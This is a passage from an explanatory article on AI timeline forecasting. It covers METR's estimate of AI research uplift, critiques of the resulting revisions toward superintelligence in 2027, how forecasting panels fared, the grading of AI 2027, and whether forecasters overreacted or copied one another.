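They conditioned their model on the new figure by keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those histories, the median arrival date for a SAR was February 2027.

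The surviving histories are unusual. In the median case, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and in the model, automation then speeds up the work further. Also requiring a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026 made the date later. A gain of 0.2 in May and 0.7 in November means the gain doubled about every three months, which is slower than in most of the histories that pass the November test alone.

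They compared this with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| The model, conditioned on a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste improving in a straight line at its recent pace | July or September 2027, depending on whether uncertainty about the settings counts |
| The growing effect on uplift of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
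| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

The extrapolations of taste, task automation and employees' uplift assume that automation doesn't speed progress up further, which would make their dates too late. But employees probably overestimate their uplift, which would make the date based on it too early. The authors settled on "2027", later than the conditioned model's February. They also investigated why their August model had been so wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

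Conditioning treats the 1.7 as certain, but it is an estimate. Suppose that before METR's report, the effect had a 4% chance of being 1.7-fold and a 96% chance of being 1.2-fold, which is in the middle of what Greenblatt had expected for the year. If the only error in METR's estimate is the noise in the benchmark scores (a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8), the report raises the chance of a 1.7-fold effect from 4% to about 31%. But METR also said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. If that range holds about 80% of the probability, the chance rises only to 7%.

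A forecaster who distrusted the August model and started from 15% would end at 66% or 24%. One can reasonably say that a model that gave METR's finding so little chance was overconfident from the start, and METR's was not the only evidence. Still, a reader who accepts METR's central estimate but takes its uncertainty seriously should end up with a later date than the conditioned model gives.

### Criticism of the move

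Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew much of his earlier support for METR's conclusions. He objects first to the step from a SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research but expect progress in other fields to wait for someone to collect data there. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. The 35% to 65% for TED-AI depends on an assumption that was in the project's model from the start.

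He also doubts that AI's help is large enough. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the trend growth of computing power for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If Anthropic did that, AI and everything else would account for only about a 1.5-fold speed-up.

Tadepalli had earlier assumed that AI made each researcher work seven times as fast, in order to explain most of METR's acceleration by AI alone. He no longer finds that figure credible. Under the square-root penalty for parallel work, people who work seven times as fast are worth 49 times as many people. This would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to keep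 the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. That implies that the newest models make them about 1.3 times as fast, which speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

These answers are probably better evidence than Anthropic's polls, because a researcher who has to name a price is less likely to exaggerate. The comparison with GPT-5.2, a model from the end of 2025, also fits METR's question fairly well, since METR measured the speed-up against a period that ended in October 2025. But the answers come from a different company, and Tadepalli thinks the actual effect is somewhat larger than they imply.

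Finally, he cites Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models nearly caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models in the autumn. If better internal models decided the pace, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. He grants that DeepMind's unreleased models may still trail.

Zvi thinks the revision went in the right direction but too far. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks the timing of the change reflects badly on those who made it, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

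Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the opposite complaint, that forecasters still trust benchmarks over the AI companies' own records of real work. This criticism applies less directly to the November revision than to earlier ones, because METR also used internal data and interviews, but METR's main published measurement still comes from benchmark scores.

Cotra, of METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of what METR found persuasive, so outsiders cannot use the figures to settle the disagreement over computing power.

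### Panels and prediction sites

Larger groups, like the named forecasters, moved their forecasts later during 2025. On Metaculus, the public forecast for strong AGI went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. The January date was about three years later than Kokotajlo's median and more than a year earlier than Lifland's, though the definitions differ. That forecast predates Opus 4.6 and everything that followed, so it is a poor guide to the crowd's current view.

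FutureSearch compared its fifteen forecasts at four points between 2023 and April 2026. Most moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their forecasts later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

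The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, about things that can be checked within a few years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own answers to the panel, along with other forecasts, in October:

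| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
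| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most of the panel on both benchmarks. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, and in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

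Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

A panel that underestimates benchmark scores may not be equally wrong about AGI. Scores rose fastest on the skills companies trained hardest, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about FrontierMath but right that models will take years to develop research judgement. Still, the panels' record weakens the common assumption that broad panels are more realistic than excited specialists.

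### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario by calculating, for each measure, how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category to keep that topic from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. By August, the project's estimate was 70% to 90%.

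The scenario's forecasts were too high in some areas and too low in others. It predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It predicted that a leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, which OpenAI reached in October. It put its leading company three to nine months ahead of rivals, but the real gap was at most about two months. It also predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI companies together by the summer of 2026, which had not happened. Revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion that month.

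The most important measure, the uplift AI gave to software research, was also the furthest behind. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that by the authors' own estimate, it was only 17% of what they had predicted. The critic thought the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, which have little direct connection with real-world ability. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The AI Futures Project said the uplift figure was low mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025.

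In November the same group judged that AI's contribution to the pace was five months ahead of the scenario. The measure had gone from 17% of the predicted value to ahead of schedule within a year. At least some of that rise is probably an artefact of measurement, because the low figure came partly from re-estimating the starting point and the high one came from a different method.

Even with that allowance, progress was faster than the forecasters had expected. When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten described it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario had one in March 2027, 23 months after publication. A date in 2030 would be 57 to 68 months after publication, or 34% to 40% of the scenario's pace. By Lifland's own measure, progress in 2025 was well ahead of his median while he was moving that median later.

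### Overreaction or learning

A forecaster can reasonably change a forecast twice, but there is a rough test of how much change is too much. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of p and reacts correctly to each piece of evidence, the squares of the later changes should add up to p × (1 − p) on average, including the final change to 0 or 1 when the answer is known.

Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, then rose to 26%. These changes are small, even though he reversed direction. Their squares add up to 0.02, compared with an expected total of 0.19 over the life of the question.

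Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 has swung much further. It was about 50% at the start of 2025 and no more than 27% in early 2026. If he holds the highest figure in the November range, it is now 65%, and the squares of these changes add up to at least 0.20. The expected total is 0.25, including the final change to 100% or 0% when the outcome is known. That change will raise his total to at least 0.32 if AGI arrives in time and 0.62 if it does not. A single forecaster can exceed the expected total by chance, so this suggests that he overreacted but doesn't prove it.

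The order of the changes points to underreaction instead. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later at each revision from February 2025 to January 2026, and earlier at each one since. People who overreact tend to partly reverse each change at the next revision, whereas a run of changes in one direction suggests that each was too small. FutureSearch made this point in April. It wrote that a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, and admitted that it had a fairly clear idea of it.

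Much of the lengthening of timelines in 2025 came from mistakes in a forecasting model and from worries about the cost of thinking time. Later evidence weakened those worries. The changes in spring 2026 followed repeated surprises on tasks the forecasters had named beforehand, with results anybody could check. The November change was the largest and relied most on evidence the forecasters could not see.

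### How far forecasters copy one another

By their own account, these forecasters influence each other a good deal. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 because Lifland and a colleague persuaded him, and to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt. Lifland says his 2024 move from 2038 to 2035 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married.

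It is sensible for forecasters to learn from well-informed colleagues, but it makes their agreement less informative. If Greenblatt changes his forecast for a good reason and Kokotajlo changes his because Greenblatt did, a tracker shows two changes based on one piece of evidence. In November the shared evidence was METR's report. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Christiano all issued warnings within weeks of it, so any reason to discount the report is also a reason to discount most of their agreement.

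The copying has limits. After the August update, a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for TED-AI had not moved closer over the previous couple of years, although the two work on the same model and see the same data. Lifland called this somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo said it was causing him increasing angst. Another reader much preferred forecasters to hold a variety of views without pressure to conform, but thought the group probably needed a simpler, unified message if it wanted to speak to the public as one body.
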